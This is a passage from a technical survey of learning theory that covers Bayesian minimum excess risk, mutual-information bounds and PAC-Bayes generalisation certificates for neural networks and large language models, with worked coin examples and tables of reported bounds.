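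They were responding to a complaint from practitioners that bounds based on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension were too pessimistic. The VC dimension of a class of classifiers is the largest number of inputs that its members can label in every possible way. It is 3 for straight-line boundaries in the plane. These bounds allow for the worst target, the worst distribution of inputs and the worst classifier that fits the sample. Averaging over the prior removes the need to allow for the worst target, and studying particular algorithms removes the need to allow for the worst classifier.

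For a class of VC dimension d, the chance that the vote errs on the nth example is at most d/n for every prior and input distribution. Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth had already constructed an algorithm that errs with probability at most d/n whatever the target is. When the target is drawn from the prior, no algorithm has a lower average error than the vote, so the vote meets the same bound. The Gibbs predictor errs at most twice as often as the vote. For some classes, there are priors and input distributions for which the vote errs with probability close to d/(2n), so the general bound can't be improved by more than a factor of about two.

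### Minimum excess risk

Xu and Raginsky extended this kind of analysis to noisy data and general loss functions in their 2020 paper. Write W for the parameter of the model (in the discussion of majority votes the letter had another meaning), Zⁿ for the sample of n examples, and (X, Y) for a new example. The model specifies how all of them arise together. Nature draws W from the prior, then draws the n examples and the new one independently from the distribution with that parameter:

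P(w, z₁, …, zₙ, z) = π(w) × P(z₁|w) × … × P(zₙ|w) × P(z|w)

The Bayes risk is the least expected loss that any rule can achieve when it predicts Y from X and the sample. Knowing W would allow a better prediction, but usually not a perfect one. The minimum excess risk (MER) is the difference:

MER = least expected loss given X and Zⁿ − least expected loss given X and W

Xu and Raginsky interpret this as splitting the uncertainty in a prediction into two parts. The loss that remains when W is known is the irreducible, or "aleatoric", part. The MER is the reducible, or "epistemic", part, which comes from not knowing W.

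The MER can't rise as n grows, because a learner with more examples can ignore the extra ones. It can't be negative either, because someone who knows W could generate an artificial sample from the model, apply the best rule for real samples to it, and do equally well on average. An earlier proposal measured the reducible part by comparing a learner who knows W with one who has no data. Xu and Raginsky criticise this measure because it doesn't shrink as data arrive.

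A small MER doesn't imply accurate predictions. Suppose Y is a function of X and W multiplied by independent noise with mean zero. Under squared loss the best forecast is 0 whether or not one knows W, so the MER is zero with no training data, even if Y has a large variance.

### The coin with a uniform prior

Let W be the bias p of a coin, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and let the loss be the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. If the forecast is f, the expected loss is

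p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

Someone who knows p forecasts f = p and has expected loss p(1 − p). The average of p is 1/2 and the average of p² is 1/3, so the irreducible part of the loss is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6.

After k heads in n tosses, the best forecast is the posterior mean, (k + 1)/(n + 2). Its error is

f − p = (k − np + 1 − 2p) / (n + 2)

For a given p, k − np has mean zero and variance np(1 − p), so the average squared error is

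[ np(1 − p) + (1 − 2p)² ] / (n + 2)²

The average of p(1 − p) is 1/6 and the average of (1 − 2p)² is 1/3. The average of the numerator is therefore n/6 + 1/3 = (n + 2)/6, and

MER = 1 / (6(n + 2))

The excess risk is 1/12 before any toss and 0.0016 after 100 tosses. The total expected loss falls from 0.250 to 0.168, close to its lower limit of 0.167.

These figures are averages over coins. After 100 tosses, the excess for a fair coin is 0.0024, about one and a half times the MER, and for a coin with two heads it is 0.0001.

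### Mutual information as an upper limit

For most models the MER has no simple formula, so Xu and Raginsky bound it using mutual information, which measures how much one random quantity reveals about another:

I(A;B) = least expected log loss for B − least expected log loss for B given A

It is zero when A and B are independent. Under log loss the MER is already a quantity of this form. Once W is known, the sample adds nothing to a prediction of Y, so

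MER = I(W; Y | X, Zⁿ)

This is the information that W would still provide about the new outcome after the learner has seen the data. For the coin, it is 0.193 nats before any toss and 0.0048 nats after 100 tosses.

The total information I(W;Zⁿ) is the sum of what each example adds about W, given the earlier ones. The labels' contributions never rise, so what the next label adds is at most the average contribution so far, and

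MER ≤ I(W;Zⁿ)/n

For 100 tosses, I(W;Zⁿ) is 1.90 and the bound is 0.019. The bound is about four times the true value because the early tosses are more informative than the later ones and raise the average.

The growth of I(W;Zⁿ) with n gives a sharper result. For a smooth model with d parameters, I(W;Zⁿ) is (d/2) ln n plus a constant, much like the divergence in a PAC-Bayes bound for d continuous parameters. One more example adds about (d/2)(ln(n + 1) − ln n), so under log loss the MER is approximately d/(2n) for large n. For the coin, this gives 0.005 after 100 tosses, close to the exact 0.0048, although a prior that extends to biases of 0 and 1 falls slightly outside the theorem's conditions. Those conditions also require different parameters to give different distributions, which rules out a model that predicts abx from two weights a and b.

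The log-loss result also bounds the MER for other losses. Under squared loss, if Y always lies between −b and b, the MER is at most 2b² times the mutual information, so the d/n rate holds here too. With heads and tails coded as ½ and −½, the bound after 100 tosses is 0.0024, and the true MER is 0.0016.

For any loss between 0 and 1, the general result is

MER ≤ √( I(W; Y | X, Zⁿ) / 2 ) ≤ √( I(W;Zⁿ) / 2n )

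The proof uses a Gibbs predictor, a randomised learner that draws a parameter W′ from the Bayes posterior and acts as if it were the true parameter. Its excess risk is at least the MER. Given the data, W and W′ have the same distribution, but the new outcome Y depends only on W. The gain from acting on W instead of W′ comes entirely from this dependence, and the change-of-measure inequality bounds that gain in terms of the mutual information.

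The square root slows the rate to √(d/n), which can be far too pessimistic. Under the 0-1 loss, the coin's MER after an even number n of tosses is exactly 1/(4(n + 1)), or about 0.0025 after 100 tosses, while the general bound gives 0.049. In *Rate-Distortion Analysis of Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning*, Hafez-Kolahi, Moniri and colleagues (2021) raised the then-open question of whether the square root is necessary for bounded losses in general. They removed it for the case where someone who knows W never makes an error, bounding the MER by three times the mutual information. Xu and Raginsky then reduced the factor from 3 to 1/ln 2, about 1.44.

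Haussler and colleagues studied this noise-free case, where the VC dimension also appears. A class of VC dimension d can label n inputs in at most about nᵈ ways, so the labels contain at most about d ln n nats of information. The MER is then of order d/n for any bounded loss. The VC dimension here describes the functions that could have generated the labels, rather than the hypotheses available to the learner as in the usual theory, and the learner can use any predictor.

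Xu and Raginsky's other method starts from the error in estimating the parameters. Suppose y = wx plus noise with variance 1, every x is 1 or −1, and the prior on w is normal with variance 1. The posterior variance of w after n examples is 1/(n + 1), which is also the MER under squared loss. For a noise-free Gaussian process, the MER under squared loss is the posterior variance of the function at a new input, averaged over inputs. For nonlinear models the method gives only upper bounds. These bounds depend on the error in estimating the function, so they can stay small even when many settings of the weights give the same function, as in large neural networks.

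### Lower bounds

Xu and Raginsky left open the question of lower bounds on the MER. An example by Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues shows that mutual information alone can't provide them. In the example, the outcome has two parts, one equal to the first parameter and the other a noisy version of the second, and the loss depends only on the first part. One observation reveals the first parameter exactly, so the MER is zero from then on. The mutual information stays positive because the sample still leaves the second parameter uncertain.

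Their solution treats learning as communication. Claude Shannon's rate-distortion theory gives the smallest average error possible when a message of limited length describes a random quantity. Here the message is the sample, which carries I(W;Zⁿ) nats of information about W. This is about (d/2) ln n in total, or (1/2) ln n per parameter. Halving the error in a number takes ln 2 nats, so (1/2) ln n nats can determine each parameter only to within about 1/√n. The squared error is then about 1/n for each parameter and d/n in total. No procedure that receives the same amount of information about W can do better, even if it doesn't have to use independent examples.

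Under squared loss this lower bound matches the upper bound, so d/n is the correct rate for models that satisfy the conditions of both results, such as linear regression with bounded noise. The lower bound also requires the set of best predictors for the different parameters to be convex, and it excludes models in which different parameters give the same predictor. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer of a network doesn't change its output, so the theorem doesn't cover ordinary neural networks. The case of infinitely many parameters was also still open.

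### Two quantities called excess risk

PAC-Bayes oracle inequalities also bound an "excess risk", but they measure it differently.

| | PAC-Bayes | Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the data | One fixed, unknown distribution | A distribution drawn from a known prior |
| Guarantee | For every distribution, with high probability or on average over samples | On average over both the prior and the samples |
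| Benchmark | Best hypothesis in H | Best prediction by someone who knows W |
| Predictors | Distributions over H | Any rule |
| Approximation error | Separate, and more data don't reduce it | None if the model and prior are correct |
| Can the learner compute it? | The bound on risk, yes; the excess risk, no | Yes, from the model alone |

The difference in benchmarks can change the sign of the answer. For the fair coin, the hypotheses 0.2 and 0.8 each had a squared-loss risk of 0.34, and their equal mixture had 0.25. Measured against the best hypothesis, the mixture has an excess of −0.09. Measured against someone who knows the coin is fair, it has an excess of 0, and no predictor can have less. (Meir and Zhang's bound uses the best mixture as its benchmark, which avoids negative values in this case.)

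A Bayesian model has no approximation error, even when the learner is unsure which of several model families is right. Xu and Raginsky put a prior on the families. The MER then includes a penalty for misidentifying the family, which they compare to approximation error, but this penalty vanishes as the data identify the right family.

The last row of the table doesn't show that a PAC-Bayes certificate uses the errors the learner actually made, whereas the MER doesn't depend on the observations, so a Bayesian can calculate it before collecting any. Futami and colleagues define a version for a particular sample, which also allows for an approximate posterior. In the coin example with a uniform prior, 54 heads in 100 tosses give a posterior variance of 0.0024, which is the extra squared loss the learner expects from not knowing the bias. That expectation relies on the model, so Futami and colleagues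 claim that their quantity captures reducible uncertainty only when the model is well specified. *Information-theoretic Analysis of Test Data Sensitivity in Uncertainty* (2023) interprets the MER in the same way and reviews an earlier extension to meta-learning, in which a learner uses data from several related tasks.

### What carries over

A PAC-Bayes bound holds for each value of W, so, as the introduction explained, it also holds inside a Bayesian model.

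Oracle inequalities also apply here and give an upper bound on the MER. With M hypotheses and a uniform prior, the Gibbs posterior at the right λ has an average risk within √(ln M / 2n) of the best hypothesis, for every data distribution. The Bayes-optimal rule does at least as well on average over the model, so the MER is at most √(ln M / 2n) plus the average approximation error.

Suppose the true classifier is one of the 1,484, so the approximation error is zero, and noise flips 5% of the labels. With 1,000 examples, the limit is 6.0 percentage points. Xu and Raginsky's square-root bound gives the same figure, because the sample can contain at most ln M nats of information about which classifier is true.

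An MER bound does not carry over in the other direction. It limits only the average excess risk over coins, and a single coin can exceed that average, as the fair coin does with 0.0024 against 0.0016. The bound can also fail completely when the truth lies outside the model. If a learner allows only biases of 0.2 and 0.8 and the coin is fair, the MER computed under the model falls towards 0 while the learner's actual excess risk stays near 0.09.

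The Bayesian analysis partly extends to learners who trust the family of distributions but not the prior. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Minimax Excess Risk* (Hafez-Kolahi, Moniri and Kasaei, 2022) describes a game in which a designer picks a learning algorithm and an adversary picks a parameter to make its excess risk as large as possible. If the adversary moves first, the designer knows the parameter and the excess risk is zero, whereas an adversary who moves second can tailor the parameter to the algorithm. The paper proves that, for bounded losses and suitably compact families, the order no longer matters when both sides can randomise. The best guarantee that holds for every parameter then equals the largest MER that any prior can produce.

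For 100 tosses of a coin, the worst prior for the learner has a density proportional to p⁴(1 − p)⁴. The best forecast under this prior after k heads is (k + 5)/110, whose excess squared loss is 0.0021 for every bias. That is higher than the minimum excess risk (MER) of 0.0016 under the uniform prior, but lower than the 0.0024 that the uniform-prior forecast has on a fair coin. In richer problems, a guarantee like this would still depend on the true distribution belonging to the model family.

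### The same formula for a different quantity

Three years before their work on the MER, Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, had proved a bound with almost the same formula in the setting of an unknown, fixed distribution. They built on work by Daniel Russo and James Zou. Let h be the hypothesis that an algorithm picks, perhaps at random, after seeing the sample. For a loss between 0 and 1,

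|average of R(h) − r(h)| ≤ √( I(Zⁿ;h) / 2n )

An algorithm that extracts little information from its sample can't overfit it by much.

The proof compares two ways of pairing a sample with a hypothesis. In the first, the algorithm picks h from the sample, and the average loss is the empirical risk. In the second, h is paired with an independent sample, and the average loss is the true risk. The KL divergence between the two joint distributions is the mutual information I(Zⁿ;h). For any λ > 0, the change of measure and Hoeffding's inequality bound the average gap between the two risks by I(Zⁿ;h)/λ + λ/(8n), and the best λ gives √(I(Zⁿ;h)/(2n)). The bound holds on average over samples, so λ can depend on the mutual information without a union bound.

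This is the averaged form of a PAC-Bayes bound with the best possible prior, for which the expected divergence equals the mutual information. *Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds* (2021) derives both kinds of bound from a single inequality of Tong Zhang's. Minimising empirical risk plus I(Zⁿ;h)/λ requires knowing the data distribution, so Xu and Raginsky replace the mutual information with an upper bound, the average divergence from a fixed prior. The Gibbs posterior minimises the resulting objective.

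The formula reappears in the Bayesian setting because W′, the parameter drawn from the posterior, has the same joint distribution with the sample as the true W. So I(W;Zⁿ) equals I(Zⁿ;W′), and the MER is at most √(I(Zⁿ;W′)/2n). Both proofs measure what changes when two dependent quantities are made independent. In the 2017 bound, these are the sample and the chosen hypothesis, whose dependence makes the training error misleadingly low. In the MER bound, they are the true parameter and the next outcome, whose dependence makes knowing W useful.

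Zero mutual information therefore means different things in the two bounds. An algorithm that ignores its sample has I(Zⁿ;h) = 0 and no generalisation gap, though its predictions may be terrible. In a Bayesian model, I(W;Zⁿ) = 0 for every n means that the data reveal nothing about W. If each example includes the outcome to be predicted, knowing W then cannot improve the best prediction.

The information terms also depend on whether the coin is fixed or random. When a learner draws W′ from the uniform-prior posterior for a fixed coin, the mutual information between W′ and the tosses approaches (1/2) ln 2, or about 0.35, as n grows, because in the limit the tosses and the posterior draw contribute equally to the variance of W′. When the coin is random, the mutual information is 1.90 after 100 tosses and keeps growing like (1/2) ln n, because W′ also carries information about the coin's bias.

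The 2017 bound gives a weaker guarantee than PAC-Bayes for a single sample. The mutual information is at most 7.3 for any algorithm that chooses among the 1,484 classifiers, so the average gap is at most 6.0 percentage points with 1,000 examples. For 95% confidence, Xu and Raginsky's theorem divides the mutual information by δ = 0.05, which widens the margin to 55 points. The union bound gives a margin of 7.2 points.

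The mutual information I(Zⁿ;h) can also be infinite. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues point out in their 2021 paper that this happens with the best Bayesian estimate of a normal mean, which is an exact function of the data, even though I(W;Zⁿ) is finite. They prove that a learner doesn't need this precision, since it can achieve the square-root bound on the excess risk with only I(W;Zⁿ) of information from the sample.

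*Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (2019) addresses the same problem by measuring the mutual information between h and each example separately. If h is the average of 100 normal observations, its mutual information with the whole sample is infinite, but with any one observation it is only 0.005 nats. *Fast Rate Information-theoretic Bounds on Generalization Errors* (2023) compares such bounds with PAC-Bayes bounds and describes them as generally tighter because they depend on the data distribution. That dependence also means that a learner who doesn't know the distribution usually can't compute them.

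## 2017 to 2026: numerical guarantees for neural networks and dependent data

A learner can compute a PAC-Bayes bound without knowing the data distribution. For large neural networks, however, generalisation bounds on the error rate used to exceed 100%. Such bounds are called vacuous because they guarantee nothing. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) gave the first nonvacuous bounds for networks with more weights than training examples.

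### Why earlier bounds exceeded 100%

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units, and its weights are the adjustable numbers on the connections between units. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains the network by repeatedly adjusting its weights slightly to reduce the loss on a few examples. One of Dziugaite and Roy's networks had 471,000 weights and learned from 55,000 images. If a computer stores each weight in 32 bits, there are finitely many such networks, and the union bound applies to all M of them. But ln M is 10.4 million, which makes the margin 975 percentage points.

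Bounds based on the VC dimension have the same problem, because a network's VC dimension is usually at least as large as its number of weights. For images of 28 by 28 pixels, a first layer of 72 units already has more weights than Dziugaite and Roy had examples. The bounds they computed from the size of the weights, for networks trained by SGD, were also vacuous, although this approach had seemed more promising.

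Dziugaite and Roy trained a network with 600 hidden units on randomly assigned labels. Its training error was 0.7%, but its error on new images was 50.8%. Any bound that holds for every network in the class and every data distribution must therefore allow a gap of at least 50 percentage points between training error and error on new data. A tighter bound has to depend on the particular weights that training found, or on the data.

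### Optimising a posterior over weights

John Langford and Rich Caruana computed PAC-Bayes bounds for networks with two hidden units in 2001. They tested how far each weight could move before the training error rose, and gave less sensitive weights wider normal distributions. In a large network a single weight hardly affects the error, so this test fails. Dziugaite and Roy instead used SGD to find the widths of the distributions.

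They first trained a network in the ordinary way. The posterior ρ was a normal distribution over weights, centred at first on the trained network, with a separate variance s for each weight. The prior π was a normal distribution centred on the random values that the weights had before training, with one variance λ for all of them. (They chose λ from a grid and paid for the choice with a union bound.) If training moved a weight from w₀ to w, that weight contributes

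½ × [ (w − w₀)²/λ + s/λ − 1 + ln(λ/s) ]

to KL(ρ‖π). A weight that keeps its prior distribution costs nothing. Moving a weight by one prior standard deviation and cutting its variance to a hundredth costs 2.3.

They then adjusted all the centres and variances to minimise the training loss plus McAllester's square-root term, with a smooth loss in place of the 0-1 loss. At each step they drew random weights from ρ and followed the gradient for that draw. Afterwards they estimated the training error of the Gibbs predictor from 150,000 draws and computed the certificate from the tighter kl-form bound.

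The task was to separate the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9 in MNIST. For the network with 471,000 weights, KL(ρ‖π) was 5,144, or about 0.01 per weight. The Gibbs predictor had a training error of 2.8% and a test error of 3.4%, and the bound on its true error was 16.1% at 96.5% confidence. The ordinary trained network had a test error of 1.8%. Across six architectures with up to 2.4 million weights, the bounds ranged from 16.1% to 22.3%. A Chernoff bound computed from held-out images was about 3%. On random labels, KL(ρ‖π) was 201,131 and the bound was correctly vacuous.

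### Priors trained on part of the sample

A prior centred on the weights before training makes the KL term in the bound large, because a good network is usually far from those weights. A learner can get a better prior by splitting the sample, as Germain and colleagues did for linear classifiers. One part is used to train a network, which becomes the centre of π. The training error in the bound is measured on the other part, and n is the size of that part. The prior is then independent of the examples used to compute the bound, as the theorem requires, while the posterior may depend on all the data.

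Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, compared the two kinds of prior on all ten MNIST digits. For a convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights across the whole image, the best bound with a random centre was 21.7%, and the Gibbs predictor's test error was 5.1%. With a trained centre, the bound was 1.55% and the test error 1.04%. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a 15-layer network with 13 million weights had a bound of 16.7% and a test error of 14.8%. For that result, 35,000 images were used to train the prior and 15,000 to compute the bound.

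García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, object that on harder tasks this is "equivalent to a train-test split pipeline" with more mathematics. The numbers largely support their objection. In the CIFAR-10 example, the divergence was only about 5 for 13 million weights, so the posterior had hardly moved from the prior. The network at the centre of the prior already had a test error of 14.9%. If it made errors at that rate on the 15,000 certifying images, a Chernoff test-set bound at 97.5% confidence would be 15.7%, a percentage point lower than the PAC-Bayes bound. On MNIST, the prior's central network and the final Gibbs predictor had the same test error, 1.04%.

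The bound was higher when the posterior learned more. With a 9-layer network and half of the CIFAR-10 data used for the prior, one training objective lowered the error from 25.2% to 23.1% and gave a bound of 37.3%. Another left the error almost unchanged at 25.4% and gave a bound of 29.0%.

Unlike a test-set bound, a PAC-Bayes bound holds for all posteriors at once, so a learner can try many of them on the certifying examples without weakening the guarantee. Frey, Zhu and Gastpar (2026) point out in *Block-Sample MAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds* that someone who changes an algorithm in response to test results strictly needs a new test set. The PAC-Bayes bound can also help to choose between training settings. In more than 600 runs on a tenth of MNIST, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues found that lower certificates went with lower test errors. But a learner who chooses among 600 priors this way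 has to add ln 600, or about 6.4, to the numerator of the bound.

### Compressed networks

Another way to keep the prior independent of the data is to compress the trained network. If a code fixed in advance stores the network in b bits, the complexity term in the Occam bound is b × ln 2. The number of weights doesn't enter the bound, and the guarantee covers a single network instead of one drawn at random.

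*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) applied this to ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Its bounds were non-vacuous but, in the paper's words, "far from tight". It estimated that a network with 10% training error and 30% test error would get a sharp bound if it were compressed to 30 kibibytes. The kl-form supports this estimate, since a file of that size contributes about 170,000 nats, or 0.13 per training image, which gives a test error bound of about 32%.

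*PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) compressed networks much further, partly by training only within a low-dimensional subspace of the weights. For MNIST, the compressed network shrank from 6.23 to 0.38 kilobytes and the error bound fell from 46% to 11.55%. For ImageNet, it shrank from 358 to 46.3 kilobytes, but the bound fell only from 96.5% to 94.1%. Random guessing has an error of 99.9% on ImageNet, so the bound shows little more than that the network learned something.

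García-Pérez and colleagues returned in 2025 to normal distributions centred on random weights. They sharpened one of the simple formulas that follow from the kl-form, replacing 2ε by ε:

R(ρ) ≤ r(ρ) + ε + √(2ε r(ρ))

For the ten classifiers in the numerical case, this gives 9.7% instead of 10.9%, while exact inversion gives 9.1%. They also trained networks on the gradient of the exactly inverted bound. After they tuned the weight on the divergence, three training objectives all gave 31.5% on MNIST, almost the same as the 31.6% that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues reported for the same architecture. This agreement suggests that the obstacle is the divergence, not the choice of formula.

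Their best CIFAR-10 bound was 73.8%, for a network with about 10,000 weights. Much of that came from the classifier's training error, whose upper limit was already 58.7%. They describe this as the first non-vacuous CIFAR-10 bound for neural networks, but Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had already reported non-vacuous bounds, as had the 2022 compression paper, which did so without data-dependent priors.

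| Work | Data | Where the prior comes from | Guaranteed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy, 2017 | MNIST, two classes | Random weights | 16.1% |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2020 | MNIST | Random weights | 21.7% |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2020 | MNIST | Part of the sample | 1.55% |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2020 | CIFAR-10 | 70% of the sample | 16.7% |
| *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds*, 2022 | MNIST | Short descriptions | 11.55% |
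| *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds*, 2022 | ImageNet | Short descriptions | 94.1% |
| García-Pérez and colleagues, 2025 | MNIST | Random weights | 31.5% |
| García-Pérez and colleagues, 2025 | CIFAR-10 | Random weights | 73.8% |

### From random weights to one network

Apart from the compression bounds, these guarantees cover a Gibbs predictor, which draws new weights for every input. Most users want one fixed network, which is often more accurate. In the fully connected MNIST network with a random prior centre, the Gibbs predictor had a test error of 9.2%, and the network at the centre of the posterior had 5.6%.

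The learner can't shrink the posterior to a point, because the divergence from a normal prior would be infinite. For the exact average of n normal observations, whose mutual information with the sample is infinite, Frey and colleagues show that no prior makes the divergence finite. They obtain a finite bound by splitting the sample into blocks and measuring how much each block alone reveals about the output. That bound holds only on average over samples, and they prove that a high-probability version that shrinks reasonably fast is impossible in general.

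Derandomisation turns a guarantee for random weights into one for a single network. One method, described in earlier sections, is to draw the weights once and keep them.

A second method uses margins, here the gap between the network's score for the correct label and its highest score for any other label. Suppose that, with probability at least 1/2, a random change to the weights moves every output by less than γ/4 on every possible input. The margin then moves by less than γ/2. Whenever the fixed network is wrong, the perturbed one has a margin below γ/2, and on the training set a perturbed margin below γ/2 implies a fixed margin below γ. Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, state the resulting bound. The risk of the fixed network is at most the fraction of training examples with a margin of γ or less, plus

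4 √( (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(6n/δ)) / (n − 1) )

Because of the factor of 4, this term alone is 122% with a divergence of 5,144 and 55,000 examples. Earlier work usually added equal noise to every weight and bounded its effect using the norms of the layers. Yi and colleagues let the noise differ between weights according to how strongly each affects the output, which gives theoretical bounds comparable to or tighter than the earlier ones.

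Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, avoid margins. Write w̄ for the average of the weights under ρ. The starting point is an identity:

R(w̄) = r(w̄) + [R(ρ) − r(ρ)] + Ω

A PAC-Bayes bound limits the bracket. The remaining term is

Ω = [R(w̄) − R(ρ)] − [r(w̄) − r(ρ)]

The Jensen gap is the loss of the averaged weights minus the average loss of a random draw from ρ. Ω is the gap on new data minus the gap on the sample. Suppose a model predicts wx, the true answer is always 0, and ρ gives w a variance of 0.01. Under squared loss, the averaged weight has a lower loss than a random draw by 0.01 times the average of x². If that average is 1.05 on the sample and 1.00 in the long run, the gap is −0.0105 on the sample and −0.0100 on new data, so Ω is only 0.0005.

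In the general case, Lemire Paquin and colleagues limit Ω by assuming that the loss and the network's outputs change smoothly with the weights. The penalty is smaller when the loss is flatter around w̄. All the added terms vanish as n grows, whereas an earlier margin method by Banerjee and others leaves a term that does not. The new result also covers unbounded losses, but it does not apply directly to the 0-1 loss because that loss is discontinuous. The general theorem contains an unspecified constant, and the CIFAR-10 experiments test a training penalty inspired by the theory rather than certifying a network's error.

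Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, leave the network as it is and certify a simpler substitute. If the network is wrong on an input, then either the substitute is wrong too or the two disagree. So

risk of the network ≤ risk of the substitute + probability that they disagree

Measuring how often the network and its substitute disagree requires fresh inputs but no labels. If the substitute has a certified risk of 3% and the two disagree on 1% of 10,000 unlabelled inputs, the network's risk is at most about 4.3%, with 90% confidence if the risk certificate and the disagreement bound each hold with 95% confidence. The substitute can come from PAC-Bayes, from compressing the network, or from training on a small subset of the data. Bazinet and colleagues applied the method to image classifiers and to two language models that classify product reviews. The method is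 most useful when labels are scarce, because with labels for the 10,000 inputs one could test the network directly.

### Dependent data and text

All these certificates assume independent examples. McAllester's proof needed that assumption, and a bounded loss, only to bound the exponential moment. *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2020) shows that a prior fixed in advance is also needed only for this purpose. Other assumptions can replace all three if they bound this moment.

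Rivasplata and colleagues let the prior π depend on the whole sample by making it a Gibbs distribution with weights proportional to exp(−λ r(h)). If λ = √n, no single example can change this prior much, which keeps the exponential moment in the bound small. When the posterior ρ equals π, the divergence is zero, and the bound on the generalisation gap is 4.1 percentage points for 60,000 examples at 95% confidence. Dziugaite and Roy had used a related idea in 2018, with a stability condition from research on data privacy. On MNIST, their tightest bound on the error was 21%, for a predictor with 12% test error.

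For dependent examples, Ralaivola, Szafranski and Stempfel (2009), in *Chromatic PAC-Bayes Bounds for Non-IID Data*, use graph colouring. Draw a point for each example and a line between any two that are dependent. Then colour the points so that no line joins two of the same colour. The examples of each colour are independent, so the ordinary moment bound applies to them, and a convexity argument combines the colours. If χ colours are enough and all examples have the same distribution,

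kl( r(ρ) ‖ R(ρ) ) ≤ (χ/n) × [ KL(ρ‖π) + ln((n + χ)/(δχ)) ]

The theorem uses the fractional chromatic number, which is sometimes smaller than the number of colours needed. If the 1,000 examples in the numerical case come in time order and each depends only on its immediate neighbours, two alternating colours are enough. The bound for the ten classifiers then rises from 9.7% to 11.9%. The method also covers ranking, where the examples are pairs of items and two pairs are dependent if they share an item.

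Text is much harder because a language model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it, so any two tokens in a document may be dependent. Every token in a document then needs its own colour, and n/χ is only about the number of documents. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, therefore treated whole documents as the independent examples. Because log loss has no upper limit, they smoothed the model's predictions so that no token gets a probability near zero. They also trained only a small set of adjustable numbers that fits in a short file. These steps gave the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models, including one with nearly a billion weights.

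Lotfi, Kuang and Amos (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, report that the 2023 approach gives vacuous bounds for models with billions of weights, and that its extreme compression produces models that write poor text. Their solution is to count tokens instead of documents. Suppose a corpus has a million documents of 1,000 tokens each, and the model fits in a one-megabyte file. For a loss between 0 and 1, the Occam margin is 166 percentage points if n is the number of documents, and 5 points if n is the number of tokens.

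Martingales allow a bound to use the number of tokens as its sample size, even though tokens are dependent. A martingale is a running total whose next change averages zero, given everything so far. Here, for a fixed model, each change is the loss on a token minus the average loss the model would have if that token were redrawn after the same preceding text. Hoeffding's inequality applies to these changes one token at a time, and multiplying the results gives the same bound on the exponential moment as for independent data, so the rest of the proof doesn't change.

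However, the theorem bounds a different quantity, the average loss on tokens redrawn in the contexts that occur in the training corpus, which can differ from the loss on new documents. With this approach and milder compression, Lotfi, Kuang and Amos obtained non-vacuous bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B.

### Explaining generalisation or only certifying it

A certificate only has to be valid and small, but an explanation should also show why training finds networks that generalise when the same architecture can memorise random labels. Dziugaite and Roy argued that a vacuous bound can't do this, and proposed that SGD succeeds when it finds a solution surrounded by a large region of weights that are nearly as good. They used optimised posteriors to measure such regions, and found that the region was large enough for a useful bound on real labels but not on random ones.

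This is not a full explanation, as they acknowledge. They found the regions by further optimisation after training, so the bounds don't explain why SGD ends up in those regions. The bounds were also about five times the actual error, and applied to a noisier predictor than the network SGD had trained.

García-Pérez and colleagues consider it very unlikely that PAC-Bayes in its current form will explain why deep learning works, because the divergence grows with the number of weights, while the number of directions that matter to the network's behaviour grows much more slowly. In their experiments with larger CIFAR-10 networks, the divergence was zero and the bound was vacuous, because any movement away from the prior increased the divergence term by more than it reduced the training-error term.

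The KL divergence also depends on how the weights represent a function. For example, if a and b in the model abx from the section on redundant parameters have independent normal posteriors with mean 1 and variance 0.01, and independent normal priors with mean 0 and variance 1, the divergence is 4.6. Multiplying a by 10 and dividing b by 10 changes no prediction but raises the divergence from the same prior to 54. Applying the same transformation to the prior returns the divergence to 4.6, because KL divergence is unchanged when one reversible transformation acts on both distributions. The size of a flat region is therefore meaningful only relative to a prior, and a prior chosen for convenience can give very different divergences for two posteriors that make the same predictions.

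One reply is to measure the divergence between distributions over functions instead of weights. The theorem still holds, and merging all the weights that give the same function never increases the divergence. Dziugaite and Roy note that large networks have many symmetries, so the true bounds might be substantially smaller than theirs. With 600 hidden units in one layer, there are 600! ways to reorder the units without changing the output. Under a prior that treats the units alike, this could lower the divergence by up to ln(600!), or about 3,240. The prior centred on random starting weights doesn't treat them alike, so that reduction doesn't apply to it. The exact divergence between functions is also hard to compute.

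Compression also addresses the concern about size, because the length of the compressed file need not grow with the number of weights. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues found that larger language models were more compressible than smaller ones and had better bounds. But the guarantee applies to the compressed model, so if that model writes poor text, the bound leaves much of the original model's ability unexplained.

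Data-dependent priors give the tightest numerical bounds but explain the least about how training on the first part of the sample led to a good network. When the trained centre of the prior already has the final error, the bound confirms that error on fresh examples, much as a test set would.

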